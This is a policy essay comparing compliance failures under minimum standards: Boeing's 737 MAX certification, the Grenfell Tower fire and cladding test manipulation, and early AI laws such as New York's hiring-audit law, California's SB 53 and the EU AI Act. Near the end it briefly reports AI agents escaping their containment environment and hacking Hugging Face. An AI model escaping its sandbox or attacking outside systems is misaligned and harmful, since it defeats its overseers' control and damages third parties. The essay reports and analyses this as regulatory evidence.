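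A much clearer failure involved an alert meant to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The approved design included the alert, but it did not work on more than 80 per cent of the planes. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. By the time of the Lion Air crash, it had delivered about 200 planes with the fault. The FAA told the House committee that safety rules did not require the alert, but that it had to work once it was part of the approved design. These planes therefore did not conform to their certificate.

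### Minimum compliance or concealment?

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, as the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) recounts. Prosecutors alleged that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about the changes to MCAS, and Boeing admitted responsibility. In 2022 a jury acquitted the only employee to stand trial.

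Some of the danger did not depend on Boeing breaking a disclosure rule, which helps separate the two explanations. If Boeing had told the FAA everything the law required, the sensor would still have escaped reassessment, and Boeing could still have assumed a four-second response and kept its ten-second test to itself.

Concealment probably mattered most for pilot training. The officials setting training requirements did not know what MCAS could do, so they could not judge whether pilots needed simulator sessions. Concealment also made the design harder to correct, although the FAA was partly to blame. Some of its staff knew about MCAS, but the information had gone to separate groups that did not combine it. The review team believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

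Poor engineering and management also played a part, including a failure to analyse a redesigned safety system, which is different from doing the legal minimum. The chief project engineer approved the 2016 redesign without knowing that MCAS depended on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He told the House committee that he had relied on his engineers' advice.

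There is some evidence of ritualism too. Some Boeing engineers described their work to the review team as meeting individual requirements, and did not necessarily understand the safety reasons behind them. The team wanted companies to aim first for a safe design, with compliance as a by-product.

### Aviation's safety record

The best argument against treating the MAX as typical is the exceptional safety record that had accompanied the same certification process. The review team's covering letter reported that airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over the previous five years. In the United States, only one airline passenger had died in more than ten years. That run ended in January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people, but the collision provides little evidence about how the FAA certifies airliners.

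Pilot training, maintenance, air traffic control and accident investigation also make flying safer. Certification's own contribution is hard to isolate because no comparable group of airliners flies without it. But aviation's safety record is still evidence against the claim that minimum standards generally prevent an industry from becoming very safe.

Aviation's design rules also keep changing, whereas most of OSHA's chemical limits date from around 1970. This may be one reason aviation has done so well under a system based on compliance. The changed-product rule weakens that advantage by allowing new planes to meet some older requirements instead of the current ones.

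### Reforms and the legal case

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to stop pushing the nose down repeatedly, and the FAA now required simulator training.

A month later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must check assumptions about pilots' behaviour before it delegates approval of a critical design feature, and it has more control over which of the manufacturers' employees can act on its behalf. The law also required the FAA to work with other countries on improving the changed-product rule.

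Some changes took years. In 2024 the FAA updated its rule on system safety assessments, drawing on recommendations an advisory group had made more than 20 years earlier. The same year it required aircraft manufacturers to adopt formal systems for managing safety risks, and gave them until 2027 to put these fully in place. Congress also relaxed one reform in the 2020 law, which had set a deadline of December 2022 for approving airliners without a modern crew-alerting system. It exempted two MAX models still awaiting approval, on condition that Boeing added other safety features. The FAA still delegates certification work to Boeing, and in 2025 it renewed the company's authority for three years.

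The criminal case ended without a trial of the company. In May 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken its 2021 agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. A year later the department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid $1.1 billion and made further improvements. Fortune (2025) reported that the judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 but wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". He said he could not block it merely because he disagreed with the government about the public interest.

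The Justice Department had argued that a jury might acquit Boeing and spare it any further punishment. Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 victims' families supported the deal (San Mateo Daily Journal, *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*), but other families appealed. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights and that it had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. In May it refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

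In August 2026 a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of Mick Ryan, a United Nations employee who died on the Ethiopian flight, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026). *Chicago jury awards $29 million to family of Irish UN worker* (Corry, 2026) called the case one of the last remaining civil suits over the crashes. *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reported that Ryan's widow had rejected settlement offers and that Boeing accepted full responsibility for the crash in court.

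## Grenfell Tower: guidance read as the standard

Airliners have to meet detailed design rules, but English building law sets broad aims and leaves most of the detail to official guidance and fire tests. Many in the building industry came to treat the guidance and tests as if they were the law. On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, spread up the outside of the building through combustible materials that contractors had recently added to its walls. It killed 72 people. The walls did not meet the legal minimum. In practice, the industry had replaced that minimum with the weaker guidance and tests, and some manufacturers cheated even on the tests.

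### One requirement, one guide and two kinds of test

The final report of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2024), a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Martin Moore-Bick, describes how the government cut the building regulations from 306 pages in 1976 to 25 in 1985 by moving the technical detail into guidance. For the outside of buildings, the law kept one broad requirement, B4(1). When contractors refurbished Grenfell Tower between 2012 and 2016, B4(1) required external walls to resist the spread of fire adequately, given the building's height, use and position.

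Approved Document B is the government's guidance on meeting the fire requirements. Designers may depart from it if the building still meets the law, and following it does not guarantee compliance. For walls more than 18 metres up, it offered two main routes. Designers could use insulation of "limited combustibility" and outer panels with a surface rated Class 0 or a European equivalent, or they could have a laboratory build a sample of the whole wall and set fire to it, in a test called BS 8414.

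Products usually qualified for Class 0 through two small tests, both intended mainly for room linings. One measures how much heat a sample 225 millimetres square gives off when its face is heated, and the other measures how far flames travel along the surface. The panels at Grenfell had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely, between two thin sheets of aluminium. In the first test, the aluminium can shield the plastic, which melts and flows away instead of catching fire. A panel can therefore do well in this test and still contain a large amount of fuel.

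The BS 8414 test is much closer to a real fire. The laboratory builds two walls at right angles, at least eight metres high, and lights a large stack of timber in an opening at the base. Sensors measure the temperature 2.5 metres and 5 metres above the opening. The wall fails if the temperature at the upper sensors rises by more than 600°C and stays there for at least 30 seconds, within 15 minutes of the heat reaching the lower ones.

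The two rows of sensors are about one storey apart, so a wall could pass the test even if fire climbed a storey in 16 minutes. Fire services usually advise people in English tower blocks to stay in their flats unless the fire reaches them. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that a wall could pass and still let fire spread too quickly for that advice to be safe.

### How the substitutes took over

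The law encouraged builders to rely on the guidance, which in practice became a prescriptive code. Under the Building Act 1984, a builder accused of breaking the regulations can cite compliance with an Approved Document in its defence, while failure to comply counts against it. The Inquiry suspected that a few firms exploited this cynically, but that many more people, including the officials who check building work, felt more comfortable with definite rules.

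The Inquiry saw many examples of professionals referring to the guidance as if it were the regulations. It did not survey the industry, so the share who made this mistake is unknown, but the mistake was not confined to one project. H. L. Malhotra, a veteran of the government's Fire Research Station, had worried about the new approach from the start, writing in 1986 that its consequences might take another two or three decades to appear.

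The guidance also became harder to understand. The 1976 regulations had made clear that laboratories had to test a surface together with any material it was bonded to. The government dropped that wording in 1985. Kingspan, an insulation manufacturer, later claimed Class 0 for a foam board after testing only its foil facing. The 1992 and 2000 editions of the guidance also warned that combustible materials might be dangerous on tall buildings even if the surface met the recommended standard. The 2006 edition kept a general warning about combustible materials but no longer mentioned that a good surface rating might not be enough.

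Even specialists confused Class 0 with being non-combustible. In 1991 a fire climbed all eleven storeys of Knowsley Heights, near Liverpool. The building's panels were combustible plastic with a Class 0 rating. The Building Research Establishment (BRE), then a government laboratory, investigated the fire. One investigator seems to have thought the rating meant that the panels could not burn, and BRE's report did not discuss how much they had contributed to the fire. BRE, which became a private organisation in 1997, made a similar mistake in a 2000 review of the guidance.

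Many people also wrongly assumed that a wall that passed the large test would comply with the law. Although failing showed that a wall was unlikely to comply, passing didn't show that it was likely to. Each result applied only to the exact combination of materials tested, so no manufacturer could honestly say that an insulation board had passed on its own.

Some firefighters made the same inference about the whole system. The London Fire Brigade knew that fires had spread over external walls abroad, but it assumed that the building regulations would prevent this in England. After a fatal fire in 2009, senior officers recognised that they could not count on buildings complying with the regulations, but they still did not train crews to deal with the consequences.

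### What the government knew about Class 0

In 1994 BRE reported to the government on full-scale tests of ten cladding systems. In one test, flames reached the top of the four-storey rig 15 minutes after ignition, although the panels were rated Class 0. Raymond Connolly, who ran the tests, concluded that small-scale tests did not reflect the danger of a complete wall.

A resident died in 1999 when fire spread up Garnock Court, a tower block in Scotland. A parliamentary committee then recommended that all external cladding should either be entirely non-combustible or pass a full-scale test. It added that the country should not wait for a fire that killed many people. The government added the full-scale test to the guidance as an option and kept Class 0. Officials had told the minister that none of the committee's recommendations was substantial, but did not explain that the committee wanted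 to rule out combustible cladding unless it passed the test.

In 2001 and 2002 BRE tested 11 products that manufacturers sold as Class 0, and only four achieved the rating. One of the four was an aluminium panel with a polyethylene core, like those later used at Grenfell. BRE also tested this panel at full scale, and the wall exceeded the external temperature limit within three minutes. After five minutes the flames were 20 metres high, about twice the height of the test facility, and staff stopped the test within six minutes.

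The seven failures suggest that buyers could not rely on manufacturers' claims, although some might have occurred because test results are hard to reproduce. The aluminium panel is more worrying because it had earned its Class 0 rating and was still extremely dangerous. Stricter policing of manufacturers' claims would have caught the seven products that failed, but not this panel.

The government did not publish the results, warn the industry or remove Class 0 from the guidance. In its written report, BRE noted that the aluminium panel had met Class 0 but was among the worst performers in two other kinds of test, and suggested that this might need further consideration. The report contained no warning that the panels were unsuitable for tall buildings. BRE's staff thought the government should decide what the results meant, while the official in charge, Anthony Burd, seems to have expected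 BRE to explain them.

It is harder to say how well officials understood the danger at that point. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry was not convinced that the results were as clear to them as to BRE's scientists. Brian Martin, who worked part-time for both organisations and helped to write the guidance, said he had regarded Class 0 as a reasonable control and had never seen Connolly's report. After almost twenty years, witnesses had also forgotten a good deal. In its report to the government on Garnock Court, BRE left out its finding that the panels were very unlikely ever to have met Class 0. The Inquiry thought someone had probably removed the finding deliberately, but could not establish who or why.

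The evidence from later years is stronger. Officials received numerous warnings between 2012 and 2017. By February 2016 they knew that some people in the industry believed builders were routinely using these panels and combustible insulation on tall buildings in breach of B4. After the 2009 Lakanal House fire in London, a coroner had called for a review of the guidance, but officials did not treat it as urgent. The Inquiry found that the government's aim of reducing regulation so dominated the department's thinking that the department ignored or delayed even matters affecting people's lives.

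### How manufacturers beat the tests

Celotex wanted to sell insulation for tall buildings, a market that Kingspan dominated. In May 2014 Celotex had BRE test a wall containing its foam board, RS5000. A pass depends on temperatures at particular points, and the wall also contained two sets of fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards, placed in critical positions to make sure that it passed.

BRE's test report did not mention the magnesium oxide boards, and the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found BRE complicit. Celotex then advertised RS5000 as acceptable for buildings above 18 metres. It disclosed in the small print that the test applied only to complete wall systems.

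Kingspan relied on a single test from 2005 to sell its K15 insulation for tall buildings generally, although the wall in that test was not typical of real ones. It changed the composition of K15 in 2006. Walls containing the new version performed disastrously in tests in 2007 and 2008, but Kingspan kept using the 2005 result to sell it. When the company later resumed testing, it tested modified or trial versions instead of the product on sale, and it relied on those results until October 2020, more than three years after the fire.

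Arconic, which made the Grenfell panels, concealed an unfavourable test. Installers could rivet the panels flat or fold them into hanging trays called cassettes, as they did at Grenfell. By early 2005 Arconic had data showing that the cassettes were very dangerous in a fire, but it kept quoting the much better rating for riveted panels without distinguishing between the two. In 2014 a French laboratory rated the riveted version class C and the cassettes class E, on a European scale from A1 down to F. Arconic did not pass these ratings on to the British body that had certified the panels.

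Carmakers lowered their emissions results with methods the rules did not forbid, such as taping over seams. The makers of cladding and insulation went much further by misleading buyers about what the laboratory had tested.

The manipulated insulation tests were probably not the main reason the fire spread so fast. Experiments at Edinburgh University showed that the panels could release far more energy than either brand of insulation. The insulation still mattered because it kept heat inside the wall.

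The Inquiry had no power to decide whether anyone had broken the law. By October 2026 the police had sent prosecutors files on 54 individuals and 20 organisations, including the housing ministry and the local council, according to Designing Buildings' *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS* (2026).

### Certifiers and their customers

Few builders could judge a fire test themselves, so they relied on certificates. The British Board of Agrément, a commercial organisation, certified both Arconic's panels and Kingspan's K15. In its 2008 certificate for the panels, the Board wrongly stated that they could be regarded as having a Class 0 surface, and it had accepted test results for a different product. It later asked Arconic repeatedly for new information, received none and renewed the certificate anyway. It also certified K15 as Class 0 without seeing any test data, and until December 2013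 it effectively let Kingspan dictate the contents of the K15 certificates.

The National House Building Council, which sold building inspections to housing developers, knew that developers were using combustible insulation on tall buildings contrary to the guidance, but it did not want to upset its customers by revealing how often. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which oversaw the certifiers, relied too much on them to be candid. Builders trusted certificates that the certifiers had based on manufacturers' claims. Managers and inspectors in nursing homes had similarly reassured one another with records that nobody checked against the care residents received.

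The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that commercial pressure prevents this kind of building inspection from serving the public properly. Boeing's certification staff and the firms that tested cars had similar conflicts of interest. But money does not explain every failure. Local Authority Building Control, a body set up by councils' inspection departments, also issued misleading certificates for Celotex and Kingspan. The council surveyor responsible for Grenfell Tower knew which kind of panel the contractors planned to use, but paid little or no attention to its certificate. He was overworked and poorly trained, and removing the certifiers' conflicts of interest would not have changed that.

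### Which standard did the tower fail?

Moore-Bick's first report, published in October 2019, found compelling evidence that the refurbished walls did not meet B4(1). They had helped the fire spread instead of resisting it. The tower also fell short of parts of the guidance.

| Standard | What it called for | What Grenfell Tower had |
|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement B4(1) | Walls that adequately resist the spread of fire | Walls that helped it spread |
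| Guidance on insulation | Limited combustibility | Combustible foam |
| Guidance on cavity barriers | Barriers to stop fire moving through gaps in the wall | An incomplete design that fell short of the guidance |
| Class 0 | A suitable surface on the panels | A certificate containing a false statement |
| BS 8414, the alternative route | A pass for the same wall system | A manipulated test of a different system |

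The architects, the main contractor and the cladding contractor either did not know the regulations and guidance or did not understand them, so the refurbishment was not a case of careful compliance with bad guidance. Each assumed that someone else was responsible for making the walls safe. Aluminium panels were chosen over zinc ones largely because the tenant management organisation, which ran the building, wanted to save money. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found no evidence that anyone who made these decisions knew what they might lead to.

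Following the guidance might not have saved the building either. The guidance restricted combustible insulation and "filler material", but the Inquiry concluded that these words did not cover the panels' plastic core. In the Edinburgh experiments, fire spread fully through a panel even when the insulation behind it was non-combustible mineral wool. A tower with Class 0 panels and mineral wool could therefore have met the guidance on both materials and still had dangerous walls that were illegal under B4(1).

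This makes Grenfell weak evidence that firms do the legal minimum and stop. It is much stronger evidence that a broad legal minimum can become ineffective when people judge compliance by something narrower. The objection that regulators take conformity as proof of safety applies here to the guidance, ratings and certificates.

Accident inquiries usually reveal little about how common a fault was elsewhere, but after Grenfell the government checked other buildings. By the end of 2025, repairs to unsafe cladding had begun or finished on 2,168 buildings, according to the housing ministry's progress report, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response* (MHCLG, 2026). Those buildings had various defects, and the number does not show how many resulted from misreading the guidance, but it is too large for Grenfell to have been one badly run project in an otherwise safe industry.

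### Hackitt's race to the bottom

The government had meanwhile asked Dame Judith Hackitt, an engineer who had chaired Britain's workplace safety regulator, to review building regulation. Her final report, in May 2018, described a "race to the bottom" in the construction industry. She blamed ignorance of the regulations and guidance, indifference to safety among firms that wanted to build quickly and cheaply, confusion over who was responsible, and weak enforcement.

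The later evidence supports much of Hackitt's diagnosis, particularly the confusion over responsibility. But a diagnosis of industry culture omits what the manufacturers and the government knew. Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan hid facts about their products from customers, so better-informed contractors might still have been misled. The government had its own test results and warnings, and chose to leave Class 0 in the guidance. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry is the better source on why these materials reached this building, because it could examine companies' internal documents and question witnesses over 312 days of hearings, while Hackitt was reviewing a whole industry.

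Hackitt thought that detailed rules discouraged people from taking responsibility, as Lord Robens had argued about workplace safety in 1972. Grenfell only partly fits that argument. The industry did rely on detailed guidance, but the law already gave designers the freedom Hackitt favoured. Going back to the old rules would not have been enough either, because the 1976 regulations also accepted Class 0 cladding. The Class 0 rating was a poor guide to how an external wall would burn, whether the rating appeared in law or in guidance.

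### Changing the law and the guidance

Hackitt did not propose a ban on combustible cladding, but the government introduced one later in 2018. It requires materials in the external walls of most residential blocks over 18 metres to reach at least European class A2. The ban also relies on laboratory tests, but they are better tests. One that can support an A2 rating measures the heat a sample releases when it is ground to powder and burned, so it detects a plastic core even under a metal skin.

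The Building Safety Act 2022 put many of Hackitt's proposals into law. It created a Building Safety Regulator, which must approve the design of a tall residential building before construction starts and check the finished work before residents move in. Developers can no longer choose who inspects these buildings. Those responsible for an occupied block must write a safety case report explaining how they manage the risks of fire and structural failure. The Nimrod safety case shows how easily writing such a report can become a box-ticking exercise, so the effect of this requirement will depend heavily on how critically the regulator reads the reports.

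The Grenfell Tower Inquiry also recommended that the government rewrite the guidance, with a clear warning in every section that the legal requirements are in the regulations and that following the guidance will not necessarily satisfy them. The warning would correct the misunderstanding directly, but builders would still have a legal incentive to follow the guidance as long as doing so helped them in court.

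The government accepted all the recommendations addressed to it. In February 2026 MHCLG reported that 12 of 61 recommendations were complete, including 4 of the 28 about construction, and expected to close 70 per cent by the end of the year. The Building Safety Regulator became a separate public body in January. The ministry also proposed a general safety requirement for construction products that existing rules did not cover.

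Removing unsafe cladding from buildings has taken longer than the government wanted. A new bill would introduce criminal penalties for obstructing repairs, according to Law360's *UK Introduces Legislation To Speed Unsafe Cladding Repairs*. MPs were still questioning witnesses about the government's cladding legislation in November 2026 (Apps, 2026, *Will the government's new remediation bill actually work?*).

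The Building Safety Regulator's *Review of Approved Document B*, a consultation that closed in June 2026, dealt partly with how designers use test results. Since 2019 the guidance has advised designers to check that a test applies to their building, because small differences in fixings, joints or air gaps can significantly change how a wall burns. Kingspan and Arconic had exploited such differences.

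The British standard BS 9414 sets out how to extend a BS 8414 result to a slightly different wall. The Inquiry had asked the government to make clear that BS 9414 cannot replace an assessment by a qualified fire engineer. The Building Safety Regulator preferred to keep the existing general wording, which does not single out any standard, and asked whether people in the industry found it clear enough.

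## The first AI laws: how companies have complied so far

English building law required safe walls and let builders decide how to achieve them. The first AI laws mostly demand less, requiring companies to publish something, such as a bias audit or a safety plan, but rarely setting a level of fairness or safety that the product must reach. New York City's law on hiring software has one of the longest records, and few employers have visibly complied with it. The laws on frontier AI are too new to show whether companies treat them as a target. At least one company has been publicly accused of breaching them, while some leading companies have taken safety steps that these laws did not require.

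### Employers who decide the law does not apply

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to screen applicants or candidates for promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the tool each year for bias by race and sex, publish the results, and tell applicants about the tool. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

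The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is the tool's selection rate for one group divided by its rate for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with it, although other laws against discrimination would apply.

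The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence. If an employer gives the score a weight of 40 per cent and the interview 35 per cent, the law applies. An employer that uses the same software but reverses the two weights may be exempt, and outsiders cannot see which weights an employer uses.

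For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, as a job applicant might. They and the researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted audits. The searches could not show how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer without an audit might not use an automated hiring tool or might have decided that its tool was exempt. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York.

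Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. That could mean the tools were fair, but employers may also have published only the good results. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, possibly most, fell below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. These clients had a financial reason to do so, because a single violation lasting all year would cost at most $547,500, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone bring a far more expensive discrimination case.

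Even an honest audit can miss discrimination. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports a Stanford study of how tools can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role. This could happen if, for example, a tool selected 50 per cent of white applicants and 30 per cent of Black applicants for office jobs, and the reverse for warehouse jobs. If equal numbers of each group applied for each job, the ratio of the two groups' selection rates would be 1.0 overall but 0.6 within each job.

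### One problem or seventeen

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mostly in response to complaints. It had received none by September 2024, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), but the lack of complaints was poor evidence of compliance. When auditors from the New York State Comptroller's office made test calls to the city's helpline, 75 per cent never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

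The Comptroller's report, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies that had posted bias audits and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about the quality of the audits and the independence of the people who did them. These are not proven violations. But the companies had all posted audits, so they were probably among the more careful employers, and the department seems to have taken most of the audits at face value.

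The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. The department has since become more aggressive in general. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with a larger budget and more staff, whose early priorities include decisions made by algorithms. It is too soon to say whether more employers will post audits as a result.

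### What the frontier laws demand

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow that plan, and report serious safety incidents to the state.

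SB 53 does not set a level of safety that models must meet, so each company largely sets its own minimum in the plan it writes. A company can comply by following a lax plan, while one with a strict plan breaks the law if it misses part of it. In other industries, this approach is called management-based regulation.

California had considered going further. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) says the bill would have prohibited some deployments and required audits. Legislators also narrowed SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns. According to a California Assembly analysis, they dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold, which had been $100 million.

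New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. It takes effect in January 2027, so there is no compliance to measure yet. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

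The EU's AI Act is more demanding on paper. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", not just describe how they would do so. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to meet this duty. Companies that sign it promise to release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, but they decide for themselves what counts as acceptable.

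| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Give to EU officials and follow |
| Required level of safety | None | None | Acceptable risk, as the company defines it |
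| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Stanford Law School's analysis argues that SB 53 provides "disclosure of intentions" when catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance. The American Enterprise Institute's report defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, takes a position between them. It describes the law as a way to collect evidence for later rules, and says California will need to become better able to check companies' claims.

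### The EU's presumption of conformity

EU law treats conformity, to a limited extent, as evidence of safety. For "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that filters job applicants, the AI Act borrows a method from product-safety law. The company goes through a conformity assessment, declares that the system complies and attaches a CE mark. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, explains that the Act relies on this process rather than on a public authority to evaluate and authorise these systems.

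European standards bodies write technical standards to support this process. Once the European Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means officials must assume that the company's system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show that it doesn't. For some biometric systems, following the standards also allows a company to do its own assessment instead of using an outside body.

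English law gave building guidance comparable legal weight before the Grenfell fire, and the danger is similar if a standard omits something important. As a safeguard, the AI Act lets national authorities order a company to fix or withdraw a high-risk system that meets every requirement but still presents a risk.

A company can also test its system under a regulator's supervision in a "regulatory sandbox", but this earns no presumption of conformity. Ahern suggests that the lack of one may deter companies. If so, the law gives them a reason to prefer following a document to working closely with a regulator.

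Nobody can yet say how the presumption works in practice for AI. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late. Even on the original timetable, most of those rules would have taken effect only in August 2026.

Companies can use the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance for frontier models until harmonised standards exist, but signing it does not create a presumption that they comply. Those that refuse to sign, as Meta did, have to show compliance in some other way.

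### Have the safety plans become weaker?

Twelve companies had published frontier safety plans by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). None of the laws in the table applied then, so the fact that a company has a plan is poor evidence that a law worked. Comparing versions of the same company's plan provides better evidence.

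Anthropic's changes are the most suggestive. It had previously committed to pause training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. TIME (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* that the company no longer promised to do so regardless of what competitors did. The change came in February, less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

The timing fits the worry that companies have a reason to promise less once a law makes their promises enforceable. But Anthropic attributed the change mainly to competition, and its new plan added regular public risk reports. Before the law, companies had also begun to make their plans conditional on rivals' behaviour. Homewood and colleagues note that by May 2025 Meta and OpenAI were defining acceptable risk partly by what competitors had released.

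One company's revision cannot show that the law caused levelling down. A proper test would need scores for every company's plan and a comparison group of developers the law does not cover. It would also need evidence on whether conduct changed, because a company can weaken its written promises and behave as before.

### Staying under the computing threshold

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a concern that companies will try to stay below the law's thresholds by keeping training runs just under 10²⁶ operations or arranging their business to keep revenue under $500 million. There is no good evidence yet that any company has done either.

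Researchers could look for a cluster of models just below the threshold, as they did with ambulance response times, but developers rarely publish how much computing they use, and outside estimates are rough. An estimate twice the true figure would put a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations at 1.2 × 10²⁶, above the threshold.

The largest companies seem to gain little by staying below California's computing threshold. Most already had safety plans, and the EU's threshold is ten times lower. SB 53 also counts the computing used to refine a model after initial training, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A smaller company whose revenue is approaching $500 million might gain more by staying under that amount.

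The threshold could also become outdated if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power. An earlier draft of SB 53 let California's attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. Under the final law, a state agency makes annual recommendations, which take effect only if the legislature acts on them. If the legislature is slow, the threshold could become as outdated as many American limits on workplace chemicals.

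### An alleged breach and a hack below the threshold

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at hacking. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own plan therefore required safeguards against the model pursuing its own goals, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It said the plan required those safeguards only when a model could also act independently over long periods, and that it had no evidence this one could. OpenAI acknowledged that the plan's wording was ambiguous.

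This is an unproven allegation, but it shows a difficulty with requiring a company to follow its own plan, because the company wrote the ambiguous sentence and is the first to interpret it. California does not appear to have penalised any developer under SB 53 so far.

In a more serious event, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said this did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A break-in that hurts nobody can fall outside two parts of the law's definition of a critical safety incident: a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

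Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, said Newsom should have signed the earlier bill. Whatever that bill's merits, the hack shows that SB 53's reporting rule can miss an event that regulators would clearly want to know about, though it isn't evidence that OpenAI aimed for the minimum.

The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models only since August 2026. Four months is too short to judge the companies' compliance or the Commission's enforcement.

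### Steps the law did not require

SB 53 does not require audits, but two of the companies it covers have given outside evaluators access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had granted six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

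These arrangements address a real weakness in outside assessment. In January, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments relied on public information and products, and that developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the rest. Some of those researchers work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, so they have an interest in more auditing, but companies did control access before these agreements. The agreements reduce that control without removing it, and a company can presumably end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient.

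Homewood and colleagues distinguish between checking that a company follows its safety plan and checking that the plan is good enough. A developer with a weak plan could pass the first check every year. Evaluators with employee-like access are better placed to judge whether the plan is good enough.

Using these evaluators clearly goes beyond what SB 53 requires, but companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice already promise to use independent outside evaluators in many cases. The Code does not require them to give evaluators the same access as employees.

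Anthropic has also slowed its own work. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continues. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

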